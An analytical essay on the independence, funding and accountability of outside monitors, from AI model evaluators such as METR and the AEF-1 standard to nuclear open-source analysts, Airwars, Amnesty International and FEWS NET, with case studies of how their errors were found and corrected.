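- **Independence.** Evaluators control what they publish and disclose their conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and offer no reward that depends on the findings.
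- **Variety.** Each company takes in several evaluators with different expertise and lets them explain where they disagree.
- **Openness.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are temporary and protect only critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- **Protection.** The company doesn't retaliate over an unflattering finding, and evaluators can be confident of keeping their funding if they publish one.
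- **Access.** Evaluators see what the company's senior risk assessors see, and can talk candidly to staff one-to-one.

Many of the signatories run or work for groups that hope to do these evaluations, so they have an interest in the terms. But the signatories also include people outside such groups, such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, and Joy Buolamwini, who is known for exposing bias in face recognition. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can evidently agree on what makes an evaluator credible.

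Accenture appears to fail the first condition because of its other business with Anthropic. The fee itself would pass, since the letter rules out only payments that depend on the findings. Anthropic's redactions are harder to judge. Information about how to train models faster is intellectual property, so the letter might allow many of them, provided Anthropic released the material later.

The OpenAI dispute exposes a gap in the protection from retaliation, which covers only the evaluators. The signatories want companies to let staff speak candidly with evaluators, and those employees may need the protection more because they could lose their jobs.

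The letter cites AEF-1, the standard for independent third-party evaluations that the forum published in December 2025. It sets minimum conditions and includes a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish with a report. Transluce, METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio have begun to use it. The signatories acknowledge that making embedded evaluation effective will take far more work.

METR's conflict policy is simpler. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the people involved contributed to the assessment, then apply the same reasonable-outsider test that Bak-Coleman used to criticize the forum. This test can catch conflicts that no checklist anticipates, such as a close friendship, but METR itself judges what an outsider would think. If METR published the write-up each time, readers could judge for themselves.

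### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman criticized the forum's independence in November, people involved in it pointed him to AEF-1. He responded on December 3 with a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), in which he imagines a man who co-founds an AI company with his sister, using their father's money. The man gives her his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluation group funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job. He worries that he would lose both the job and any future invitation if his report were critical, so he writes a favorable one. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these ties.

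#### Recent and future employers

One question on the checklist is whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. It doesn't cover someone who left last month or has a job offer. Scientific journals usually count past interests too, and *PNAS*, for example, goes back 48 months. Bak-Coleman found such cases at METR, which answered "No" to the employment question in its Anthropic assessment despite the job talks. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR also worked on the May report, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't mention this.

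In the first case, METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in the same assessment, which is a partial answer. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts clearly, and a pending job offer surely counts. But a less scrupulous evaluator could answer the specific question truthfully and disclose nothing more. The forum could fix this by extending the question to cover the past four years and any current job talks. Disclosure would be enough, and a four-year ban would exclude many of the few people who know how the most advanced models are built.

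#### Rival companies

AEF-1 doesn't allow the company under evaluation to control the evaluator, but according to Bak-Coleman it doesn't expressly rule out control by a competitor. His example is Goodfire, which received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't prevent the assessment.

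Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that it does. Anthropic's stake in Goodfire would push Goodfire toward harshness, because a damaging report on OpenAI could help Anthropic. So a reassuring report from Goodfire would deserve a little extra weight and a damning one a little less. Two American heart associations have a useful rule for such cases in writing medical guidelines, which lets an expert with ties to the maker of a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected.

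#### Family and friends

AEF-1 covers shares that a spouse or partner owns directly, but it wouldn't cover the hypothetical man's sister. The real ties around METR are mostly social. A checklist can't list every kind of friendship, but it could include a question, answerable without names, about whether anyone on the team has a relative, partner, housemate or close friend at the company, and whether that person worked on what the team is assessing.

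#### Future access

Evaluators' dependence on companies for access is the hardest objection to answer, because disclosing it doesn't remove it. METR admits in its Anthropic assessment that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, and it still needs that access. A company could weaken the incentive to hold back criticism by promising access for a fixed period, such as three years, whatever the evaluator publishes. It could also agree to announce and explain any early end to the arrangement. Neither promise would be as strong as a legal right of entry.

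#### Donors' stakes

Bak-Coleman also objects that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Evaluators may not know what their donors own, and a donor who gives 1 percent of the budget hardly matters. A workable rule would apply only to donors who provide, say, a tenth or more of an evaluator's income, and would require them to disclose any large stake in a company the evaluator assesses, including stakes held through a foundation. Donors who found this too intrusive could give less or give elsewhere.

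Bak-Coleman's other complaints matter less. For example, he points out that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages, whereas a well-known policy for medical journals takes about one, and that roughly a third of AEF-1's 39 references are to work by the forum's own members. A long standard with a narrow bibliography can still be good. His objections mostly call for extra questions on a checklist, which would be easy to add, and they don't show that any particular finding was wrong.

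### Who should pay the evaluators

An AI company can pay its evaluators quickly and has plenty of money. But it can also decline to renew their contract, and the studies of auditors and credit raters give good reason to worry about evaluators who are paid by the company they judge. A long contract with a fixed fee would help, especially if the company couldn't cancel it after a bad report.

Donors have no need to protect an AI company's product unless they own part of the company. Their funding has let METR refuse the companies' money. But donors may prefer alarming findings, and Stan expects their giving to depend increasingly on AI companies' share prices. Donors also can't make a company give evaluators access, and METR had to accept Anthropic's redactions even though it has plenty of donors.

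**An industry pool** would stop any one company from controlling an evaluator's income. If five companies paid equal shares, the evaluator would have five effective funders. All five might still prefer lenient inspections, so it matters who runs the pool. The central fund in Gujarat operated together with random assignment of auditors and independent checks on their readings. A pool that let each company choose its own evaluator would lack the random assignment.

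The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. The federation objects that safety claims about AI now rely on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies choose. A clearinghouse could end that practice if it assigned the evaluators itself. It would also have a lot of power over them, since losing accreditation could put a small group out of business, and its board would therefore need the same scrutiny that METR gets now.

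Government is the only payer that could also compel access, but it has its own interests. An administration that wants its country to lead in AI may not welcome a finding that the leading company should slow down. Government priorities can also change quickly, as the State Department's abrupt end to the Yale lab's funding shows.

US bank examiners and nuclear inspectors work for the government, but the main regulator of national banks is funded by fees from those banks, and the nuclear regulator recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses. Although the industry pays, no company can choose its inspector, withhold the fee or refuse entry. AI companies haven't yet adopted this part of the bank examiner model.

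Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Funding may be the easiest of these for a company to concede. The proposal would change more if it let someone other than Anthropic choose the evaluators, settle disputes over redactions, and decide when the evaluators' access ends.

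## How monitors' errors are found and corrected

No regulator licenses nongovernment monitors or fines them for mistakes. The people who catch their errors are mostly rivals, journalists, the groups they accuse and sometimes their own staff. How well this works depends on the kind of error.

An error of fact is a false statement about something people can check, such as whether a building exists. An error of inference is a conclusion stronger than the evidence for it, as when someone sees tunnels and concludes they are full of warheads. An error of emphasis gives a false impression without stating anything false. An error of disclosure hides something readers need to judge the finding, such as who paid for it. Errors of fact are usually the easiest to correct, because a critic can point to the right answer. Errors of emphasis are harder, since the monitor can reply that every sentence was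 true.

### What can hold a monitor to account

| Means | What it catches best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published data and methods | Wrong facts and faulty calculations | Whatever the monitor left out |
| Rival analysts | Wrong facts and weak inferences in their own field | Mistakes the whole field shares |
| Correction policies | Small errors of fact that someone reports | Emphasis, and errors the monitor won't admit |
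| Outside review | Inference, emphasis and failures of internal checking | Whatever the monitor keeps from the reviewers |
| Defamation law | False accusations against a named person or company | False reassurance, opinions and most claims about governments |
| Funders | Misspent money and errors that embarrass them | Errors that suit them |
| Staff | Hidden ties and ignored warnings | Assumptions that everyone there shares |

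Published data help expose errors only if someone with the skill and time checks them. A correction policy is most useful when it keeps the original text available and lists each change, because an unannounced edit hides the mistake from anyone tracking the monitor's accuracy. Funders have the most power, since they can stop paying, but a donor who likes a group's message has little reason to look for exaggeration in it.

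Defamation law lets people sue over a false accusation but usually not over a false all-clear, which rarely damages anyone's reputation. Monitors therefore face more legal risk from false alarms than from misses, so they require stronger evidence before raising an alarm. In the United States, a public figure who sues has to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored signs that it was, and a government can't sue for libel at all. A rich company can still threaten to sue over a true report, and a small group may not be able to afford the defense.

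Human rights investigators have a written standard, the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, which the UN human rights office and a center at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2020. It explains how to collect, preserve and verify online material so that courts can use it. Nobody enforces the protocol, although a judge may give little weight to evidence that an investigator handled badly. Most reports never reach a judge. AEF-1, the standard for AI evaluators, is also voluntary. Some people have suggested a central authority for open-source investigations, but Ashdown reports that practitioners foresaw considerable difficulties. One problem is that policing expert judgment in public debate can conflict with freedom of expression.

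### The secret site that made identity cards

On February 24, 2015, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the exile group that had exposed Natanz, claimed that Iran had been enriching uranium since 2008 at another secret site, Lavizan-3, deep beneath the northeastern suburbs of Tehran (Washington Times 2015). According to Fox News, the group described a 650-foot tunnel leading to four halls. It demanded that the United States continue nuclear talks only if inspectors could visit immediately. The next day, members of Congress questioned Secretary of State John Kerry, who said that officials knew of the facility but that it "has not been revealed yet as a nuclear facility."

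Phil Baxter, a doctoral student, published one of the first rebuttals, *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story* (2015), within days. He looked for things an enrichment plant would need and found no electrical substation. Snow lay unbroken in winter pictures, though warm air from underground vents would have melted patches of it. More than a dozen images from ten years showed no vehicles on the grounds, and the earth above the supposed halls had been undisturbed since 2004. A lead door also made no sense, because a few sheets of paper can stop uranium's main radiation.

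Lewis writes in *Applying New Tools to Nonproliferation* that his team then found a witness, a European contractor who had uploaded GPS records of his trips to the building. It belonged to a company called Matiran (Defense One's account misspells it as Maritan). The GPS records showed him driving without delay past the places where the exiles said there were roadblocks. He told Lewis that the company made identity documents, as it claimed, and that foreign contractors visited regularly.

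The correction took about a week and did little harm beyond some awkward questions for Kerry. Lewis contrasts this with 1998, when someone leaked that US intelligence suspected North Korea of building a nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. The Clinton administration reviewed its whole North Korea policy and negotiated a visit, and inspectors found that the site suited neither a reactor nor a plant for extracting plutonium. Lewis thinks the lost months helped prevent a missile agreement.

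Lewis credits open information for the better outcome in 2015. It probably helped, but Kerry's answer suggests that the government already had its own information about Matiran, so it might have rejected the claim anyway. Lewis also makes two small errors, dating the announcement to 2014 and placing the site in the northwest of the city. Neither affects his argument, whereas the exiles' case depended heavily on the door.

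### Phillip Karber's 3,000 warheads

On September 26, 2011, Georgetown professor Phillip Karber presented his students' study of China's tunnels at a seminar in Washington and suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear weapons. The tunnels were real, but what he inferred from them was wrong, and so were his sources for the number of warheads.

Karber asked why China would dig thousands of miles of tunnels for a few hundred warheads. Carnegie Endowment (2011) answered a month later that a country that fears losing a small arsenal to a surprise attack has good reason to hide it well. Kristensen's *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons* (2011) then showed that China lacked the materials for an arsenal that large. It would need 9 to 12 tons of plutonium, of which China had about 1.8, and at least 45 tons of highly enriched uranium, of which China had about 16.

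Jeffrey Lewis and Gregory Kulacki, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, traced the source of one of Karber's figures, 2,350 warheads. Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011), which Lewis wrote, gives the chain as they reconstructed it:

1. In 1986 an American writer, Bradley Hahn, published estimates of China's arsenal in a naval magazine.
2. A Hong Kong magazine, *The Trend*, apparently copied them with small changes in 1995.
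3. A mathematics professor summarized the article on an internet discussion board and mistakenly attributed the numbers to a leaked Chinese military document.
4. An anonymous user added an invented list of Chinese nuclear factories.
5. An essay under a Singapore student's name repeated all this, and Chinese bloggers discussed it.
6. Karber cited the bloggers.

Kulacki found the magazine article by searching through back issues in Hong Kong. Karber then revised his slide, but Kulacki (2011), in *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue*, pointed out that it still relied on the same article. The revised slide kept the factual error and also failed to disclose the magazine as its source. It credited "PRC '95 data," although the blog post it cited named *The Trend* in its first sentence.

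Specialists had refuted the estimate within about eleven weeks of the seminar, but the correction took longer to reach other people. The Washington Post had given the study prominent coverage and, according to Lewis, did not print letters from him or Kulacki. In April 2012 a House Armed Services Committee (2012) draft included a report on whether US forces could destroy certain tunnel sites, probably in part because of Karber's work. The head of US Strategic Command, General Robert Kehler, did not publicly reject the high estimates until that August. Kristensen, in *STRATCOM Commander Rejects High Estimates for Chinese Nuclear Arsenal*, quotes him as saying China had "several hundred" warheads.

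Even then, the study kept some of its reputation. The Living Library's *Use big data and crowdsourcing to detect nuclear proliferation, says DSB* describes a later report by Pentagon advisers that treated the students' work as proof that crowdsourcing could help analysts. That may be fair to the students' translations and maps, but the episode is at least as much a warning about crowdsourcing. Rival analysts can show that a number is wrong, but they can't make everyone who repeated it retract it.

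### Amnesty International's press release on Ukraine

On August 4, 2022, Amnesty International accused Ukrainian forces of endangering civilians by basing themselves in populated areas, including schools and hospitals. According to the Atlantic Council's *Amnesty announces review as Ukraine report backlash continues*, the head of Amnesty's Ukrainian branch, a co-founder of its Swedish section and as many as 80 members in Norway resigned in response. Russian officials used the findings to try to justify Russia's attacks.

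Amnesty appointed a team to review how it had produced the press release, and a panel of lawyers to review its legal claims. Amnesty International's *Ukraine Organizational Report* (2023) summarizes what they found. The main factual claim held up, since Amnesty had reasonable evidence that troops had placed themselves near civilians. But several other things were wrong:

- **Fact:** The release claimed that satellite images had helped confirm that troops were near civilians. They had confirmed only destruction around the sites.
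- **Inference:** Amnesty stated that Ukraine had broken the laws of war by not doing everything feasible to protect civilians. It didn't know whether evacuations were feasible, so it should have written that Ukraine might have broken them.
- **Emphasis:** The panel questioned the word "pattern," which implied that the cases were typical, and the review advised more care with words like "tactics" in the headline.

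Amnesty's staff caught at least one of the errors before publication. Its imagery analysts asked for the satellite sentence to be removed, but the organization published it anyway. Others warned of different problems, but no one recorded all the objections in one place, so reviewers, including the secretary general, commented without knowing what earlier reviewers had disputed. Amnesty Ukraine didn't see the text until July 22, when it was nearly final.

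The review team found no sign of undue outside influence, so donors do not appear to have pushed Amnesty into this serious error. The error came partly from a wish to be impartial. Amnesty had published more than two dozen items on Russian violations and wanted to cover both sides, although its own policy warns against giving two sides equal prominence when one has committed far more abuses.

The correction took about nine months and was secret for part of that time. The New York Times' *Unreleased Report Finds Faults in Amnesty International's Criticism of Ukraine* revealed that Amnesty's board had held the lawyers' 18-page report for months. The main weakness of this kind of check is that a monitor that commissions its own review can delay the result. Still, Amnesty eventually published findings that embarrassed it. It also recommended that final approvers see a full record of objections,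 which would help with later errors too.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, its test of advanced mathematics. The problems were new and unpublished, so a model shouldn't have been able to learn the answers in training. Leading models solved fewer than 2 percent of them. That December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25 percent. Around the same time, Epoch first disclosed that OpenAI had supported the test.

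The following month, a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong that mathematicians had written problems without knowing about OpenAI's role. *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Besiroglu also confirmed that OpenAI could see many of the problems and solutions, but said the company had agreed verbally not to train on them.

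Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then gave a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It had access to the solutions for all but 50, whose questions it would receive without the answers. Besiroglu had described this holdout set as a way to verify results independently, but Epoch was still finalizing it, so it couldn't have served as a check on o3's score when OpenAI announced the result.

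The contract was also less restrictive than the apology had suggested. Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November launch and received only shortly before the o3 announcement. But Epoch was free to tell the mathematicians that some AI company was paying, and many of them didn't know because it chose not to tell them.

No evidence came out that OpenAI had trained on the problems, though it hadn't answered Fortune's question about this when Meyer's article appeared. Even if a company keeps a promise not to train on the problems, it could test many versions of a model on them and keep whichever did best, which would tend to raise the score.

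Rival analysts would have struggled to find this error because both the problems and the contract were secret. It took someone who had worked on the project to find it, and Epoch corrected the record about two months after the launch. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about company funding and data access before they start work, and to make that information public. Epoch lost some trust, but OpenAI remained a client and had already commissioned harder problems.

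### The "AI 2027" forecast

In April 2025 a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027," a detailed story in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. An accompanying model estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder," an AI that could do any programming task the company's best engineer could, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extended METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete.

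That June, the pseudonymous critic titotal (2025) examined the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the critique for errors before it came out. Much of it concerned an assumption that task length might grow faster than exponentially, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

This assumption makes a great difference. If every doubling takes six months, tasks become about 1,000 times longer in five years. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last. The total time for an endless series of doublings is then:

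6 + (6 × 0.9) + (6 × 0.9²) + … = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

In this kind of model, the AI can complete tasks of any length after five years, however short the tasks it could do at the start. The result depends much less on current data than on the guess about how quickly the doublings speed up.

The forecasters had published their code, so outsiders could test it. *The practical value of flawed models* describes one such test. Its author turned off the faster-than-exponential growth because it looked suspicious, but missed many of the problems titotal found. Even with the code available, finding the errors took a very patient reader.

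In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, published in December, Lifland and colleagues (2025) rejected most of the criticisms but admitted several mistakes. They had paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Fixing one bug that titotal found pushed the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. All the fixes together, including a few of the forecasters' own, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent.

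The bug had also made the model fit past data badly. The forecasters admitted that they hadn't checked the fit before publication. Checking it might well have exposed the bug in April. They also admitted that the corrected version's better fit was partly luck.

They kept faster-than-exponential growth as a possibility, and now think they should have given it more than the original 45 percent weight. They argue that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have no limit on task length, and that steady doubling could never get it there. That is a good argument that growth must speed up at some point if AI is to become that capable, but it doesn't show that the speedup has begun, which a forecast for 2027 needs.

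The title of *AI 2027* also emphasized an earlier year than the forecasters expected, and anyone who remembered only the title came away with that year. Mowshowitz notes in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had moved his median to 2028 by the time of the critique. According to the LessWrong discussion of that article, the team's medians were already later than 2027 before publication, when it seemed too late to rewrite the story.

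The forecasts have since moved back toward the year in the title. In a November 2026 update, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down. This is a different milestone from a superhuman coder, and the change is based on new evidence about how fast AI is speeding up research. It doesn't mean the 2025 code was right, since a model with a bug can still give a date that turns out to be close.

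### How to score a monitor's record

A reader who wants to judge a monitor by its record can do it in five steps:

1. Collect its dated claims from a whole period, such as every main finding in five years of annual reports. Picking famous examples will distort the result.
2. Set aside claims too vague to check, but count them. A monitor that makes mostly vague claims has hardly any record.
3. Compare the others with what happened, using a source that doesn't rely on the monitor.
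4. See whether the errors mostly go in one direction.
5. Look for corrections, especially ones that weaken the monitor's usual message.

The nuclear cases show what this looks like.

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, 1984: China will have 818 warheads by 1994 | Far too high; US estimates in the mid-1990s were 200 to 300 |
| Iranian exiles, 2002: Iran is building a secret nuclear site at Natanz | Right |
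| Karber, 2011: China may have 3,000 warheads | Far too high |
| Kristensen, 2011: China has about 240 warheads | Fits Kehler's "several hundred" |
| Kristensen, 2011: no vast expansion is in sight | Right at first; analysts found the silo fields ten years later |
| Iranian exiles, 2013: Iran has another secret nuclear site | Too vague to score; Carnegie Endowment (2013) noted that they named no specific nuclear purpose |
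| Iranian exiles, 2015: Iran is enriching uranium at Lavizan-3 | Almost certainly wrong |

Kristensen's estimate of 240 deserves less credit than it seems to, because he based it partly on statements from US intelligence, which Kehler was also drawing on. Errors can also change direction. Official forecasts of China's arsenal were too high for decades, but in 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, said that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made" (quoted in Schneider 2026, *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*). Someone who had learned to discount such forecasts would have missed the change. Even so, the 620 or so warheads that Kristensen and colleagues estimate for 2026 are about a fifth of Karber's figure for 2011.

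When a monitor gives probabilities, the Brier score measures how close they were:

score = (p − o)²

The Brier score measures a forecast's error by squaring the difference between the probability the monitor gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Saying "50 percent" every time scores 0.25, so a monitor with a higher average would have scored better by doing that. The score doesn't show whether a monitor overstates or understates danger, but a reader can check by comparing the average probability it gave with the share of its warnings that came true. If those figures were 60 percent and 40 percent, the monitor overstated the danger by 20 percentage points.

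Corrections are useful evidence because a monitor has some choice about making them. Honest mistakes should go in both directions, although four corrections would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The AI 2027 corrections count in the forecasters' favor because they made an alarming forecast less alarming. But skeptics had found most of the mistakes, and they look hardest for errors that exaggerate. A group with no published corrections may be careful or may not publish the corrections it makes.

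Scoring forecasts works badly for rare events. Suppose one monitor puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 percent and another puts it at 10 percent. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 90 percent if the first is right and 35 percent if the second is. Such a decade would therefore favor the lower estimate by less than three to one.

Warnings are harder to check when they help prevent the event they predict, because a successful warning then looks like a false alarm. Yale's researchers warned for almost two years that the RSF would attack El Fasher, and the city's fall proved them right. If diplomats had used those warnings to stop the attack, the researchers' prediction would now look wrong.

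## Why governments and companies accept or dismiss findings

Governments and companies often respond to a finding within hours, before anyone outside could check it. Readers tend to treat the response as a verdict, although officials may have reasons for praising or rejecting a report that have little to do with whether it is true. They can respond in five ways:

- **Citing the finding** means repeating it in public with approval, which costs almost nothing.
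- **Acting on it** means doing something because of it, such as changing a policy, admitting a death or delaying a product.
- **Ignoring it** means neither investigating nor answering.
- **Disputing its evidence** means giving a reason why it might be wrong, such as an outdated population figure.
- **Attacking its source** means questioning the monitor's motives, money or right to judge.

Officials are more likely to accept a finding if their own secret or internal data confirm it, if it suits a policy they already have, and if acting on it would require little of them. Findings from a monitor with a good record are harder to dismiss, and public pressure can make silence more damaging than an admission. Of these factors, only the confirming data and the monitor's record are strong evidence of whether the finding is true.

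### The US military and the silo fields

FAS announced the silos near Hami in July 2021. Within days, US Strategic Command, which oversees America's nuclear arsenal, tweeted a link to the New York Times story and wrote that the public had discovered "what we have been saying all along" (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. warns China is building more nuclear missile silos*, 2021). Its head, Admiral Charles Richard, joked in August that he usually had to pay people to do such work, and suggested that the analysts keep looking (The War Zone, *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking*).

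The Pentagon had almost every reason to accept the finding. It fitted the Pentagon's own forecasts and probably its satellite images, and the Pentagon was using China's nuclear growth to argue for an expensive program to modernize US weapons. The Pentagon could also cite the finding without changing any policy. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had a good record, too. Its *China’s Expanding Missile Training Area* recounts that the Pentagon's 2020 report to Congress had credited FAS with finding silos at a Chinese training range.

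The Cipher Brief calls this "opportunistic enlistment." Officials amplify outside work when it helps them, though they neither commission nor control it. The War Zone found it odd that the Pentagon relied on outsiders instead of releasing its own declassified pictures. One likely reason is that the FAS images let the Pentagon make its argument without revealing what its satellites could see.

Later that year the Pentagon reported that China had begun building at least three silo fields, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon warns of China's progress toward nuclear triad*. This agreement with FAS is weaker evidence that the Pentagon respects the group's work than it seems, because a high silo count was useful to the Pentagon. Its reaction to FAS's more recent finding that China has not visibly loaded most of the silos would be a better test.

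China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the situation. Hu Xijin, the editor of the state-owned *Global Times*, accused American institutions and media of hyping the reports to put pressure on China. His complaint about their motives gave readers no reason to doubt the finding, because he didn't deny that the silos existed and he urged China to speed up work on its nuclear deterrent.

### The coalition's changing treatment of Airwars

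The US-led coalition that began bombing the Islamic State in 2014 responded to Airwars in all five ways over the next eight years. At first it mostly ignored outside reports. By August 2015, US Central Command had admitted two civilian deaths, while Airwars had published the names of more than 260 victims, according to The Intercept (2015). Airwars later found that, as of May 2016, the military had not assessed 60 percent of alleged incidents.

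US monitoring improved after President Obama issued an order on civilian casualties in July 2016, and from the summer of 2017 the coalition worked directly with Airwars. The coalition's former commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, still attacked Airwars that year. He wrote in his *Response to Samuel Oakford on ForeignPolicy.com*, which Airwars published in full, that the group's claims were often "unsupported by fact" and strengthened the Islamic State's hold on civilians.

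Townsend also disputed the evidence, which gives readers more to assess. He wrote that the coalition had assessed 270 of Airwars' allegations and found 258 "non-credible." In 119 of those cases it had carried out no strike nearby, and 60 allegations were too vague about time and place to assess. Both are good reasons to reject a report. But he described the other 79 as lacking evidence "or still being assessed," so his total included some cases the coalition hadn't finished checking.

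He added that only 0.32 percent of the coalition's attacks had led to a credible report of civilian casualties. The coalition itself decided which reports were credible, so the figure is not evidence that it judged them correctly.

CENTCOM explained in a press release that the label "non-credible" often indicated only a lack of evidence, and was not a denial that civilians had been harmed or a comment on the source's credibility. Townsend used it both to deny harm and to question the source's credibility.

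Internal data can be wrong too. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) describes a March 2017 strike on a school in Raqqa, Syria, that American forces believed the Islamic State was using. From the air, the military could not see the people crushed inside. It had no video of civilian casualties and declared the reports of them not credible. It acknowledged the deaths only after outside groups shared evidence from the ground.

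The New York Times later sued for the coalition's secret assessments and published more than 1,300 of them. Piper, Dyke and Varghese (2022) used them to trace what happened to information the coalition had requested from Airwars. They matched Airwars' replies to 70 cases, and the coalition had accepted responsibility in three. In at least 18 of the cases Airwars tracked, the coalition had closed the file before Airwars replied, and there was no sign that it reopened any of them.

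One of those files concerned three women reportedly killed near a roundabout in Tabaqa. The coalition asked for coordinates in November 2017, and Airwars sent them with a satellite image. The coalition had already rejected the case because the claim was not specific enough.

Airwars was a party to the dispute it was checking, and the coalition may have been more likely to query the unclear cases. But weak evidence can't explain why the coalition closed a file before the evidence arrived.

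The coalition did accept some of Airwars' reports. In one 2018 release, CENTCOM credited Airwars for two incidents that each killed two civilians, and rejected 266 other reports. That September the coalition rejected all 104 reports it assessed, even as Airwars praised it for sharing data better, according to Air Force Times' *Defeat ISIS coalition finds no civilian casualty reports credible in September* (2018). Hopkins (2020), an Airwars researcher, writes that Airwars was the source for more than half of the incidents the coalition conceded in 2019. The military relied on outside sources for 58 percent of the civilian casualties it identified from 2015 to 2017, according to a 2018 Joint Staff review cited by TRT World.

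Public pressure brought the largest change. After reporters exposed several botched strikes, the Pentagon ordered an overhaul in January 2022, and its spokesman, John Kirby, acknowledged that press reporting had informed some of the thinking behind it, according to Nextgov's *After 20 Years of Civilian Drone Strike Deaths* (2022). RAND had found that independent estimates of civilian deaths in Syria in 2019 ranged from 490 to 1,118, while the Pentagon's figure was 21.

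RAND researcher Mike McNerney called Airwars' procedures "very rigorous" and the military's "flawed by comparison," according to *Military Ordered to Overhaul Effort to Prevent Civilian Casualties After Botched Airstrikes* (Tritten, 2022). RAND gets more than half of its funding from the federal government, according to the Foundation for Freedom Online, so his assessment went against RAND's financial interest. The Department of Defense's *CY2022 Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in U.S. Military Operations* says the Pentagon must now explain each year how it uses information from nongovernmental sources.

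Airwars and the coalition never agreed on how many civilians the coalition had killed. In February 2022 Airwars estimated at least 8,168, while the coalition accepted 1,417. Airwars's estimate could be wrong despite its rigorous procedures, because it depends on local reports from places that few investigators could reach. But the coalition had a strong reason to keep its own number low, since every death it accepted weakened its claim that its air war was exceptionally precise.

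### The famine alert that USAID withdrew

The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) forecasts hunger crises worldwide. USAID created it in the 1980s and was still funding it in December 2024. On December 23, FEWS NET published a report warning of famine in northern Gaza under what it called Israel's "near-total blockade." The US ambassador to Israel, Jacob Lew, publicly called the report irresponsible, and FEWS NET took it down hours later, according to Jewish Insider (2024).

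Lew's reason was that the alert relied on outdated figures for how many people remained in the area, which thousands had recently fled. USAID told the Associated Press that, before Lew commented, it had seen a draft, pointed out discrepancies in the population estimates, and asked for changes. FEWS NET published the alert anyway, so USAID asked for a retraction. Knickmeyer (2024) reports both this account and the critics' in *Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning*.

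The population figure mattered less than the dispute suggested. One test for famine is whether hunger and related illness kill at least two people in every 10,000 each day:

deaths per day at the threshold = 2 × (population / 10,000)

That comes to 15 deaths a day if 75,000 people remain (the top of the range Lew cited) and two a day if only 10,000 do. FEWS NET had forecast between two and 15 deaths a day and said in its report that the warning would hold even if as few as 10,000 people were left, so it had apparently already allowed for the uncertainty. USAID's question was still fair, because the same food goes further among fewer people, but a note explaining the uncertainty would have answered it without removing the alert.

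The Biden administration had threatened to restrict military support unless Israel let in more aid, but had recently decided not to, saying that Israel was making improvements. Accepting the famine alert would have made that decision hard to defend. Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, accused USAID of letting politics interfere. Scott Paul of Oxfam America took no position on the data but objected that Lew had used his political power to undermine an expert agency. Israel's foreign ministry told FEWS NET to stop spreading lies.

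The alert gave much the same warning as FEWS NET's *Famine (IPC Phase 5) Will Likely Occur in North Gaza* had in November. In January 2025 a ceasefire let far more food into Gaza, so the forecast was never tested.

This case also shows that a quick look at the funding can mislead. The US government paid for the alert but didn't want it, so the funding was a reason to trust FEWS NET more. But the funding also gave USAID the power to have the alert withdrawn. Airwars didn't work for the coalition, so it could keep publishing when Townsend attacked it.

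### When officials and companies accept AI watchdogs

Official contracts are a stronger form of acceptance than praise, because an agency that pays for advice presumably expects to use it. METR's work for the European AI Office, for example, shows that the office values METR's methods, but not that European officials agree with METR about how dangerous any particular model is.

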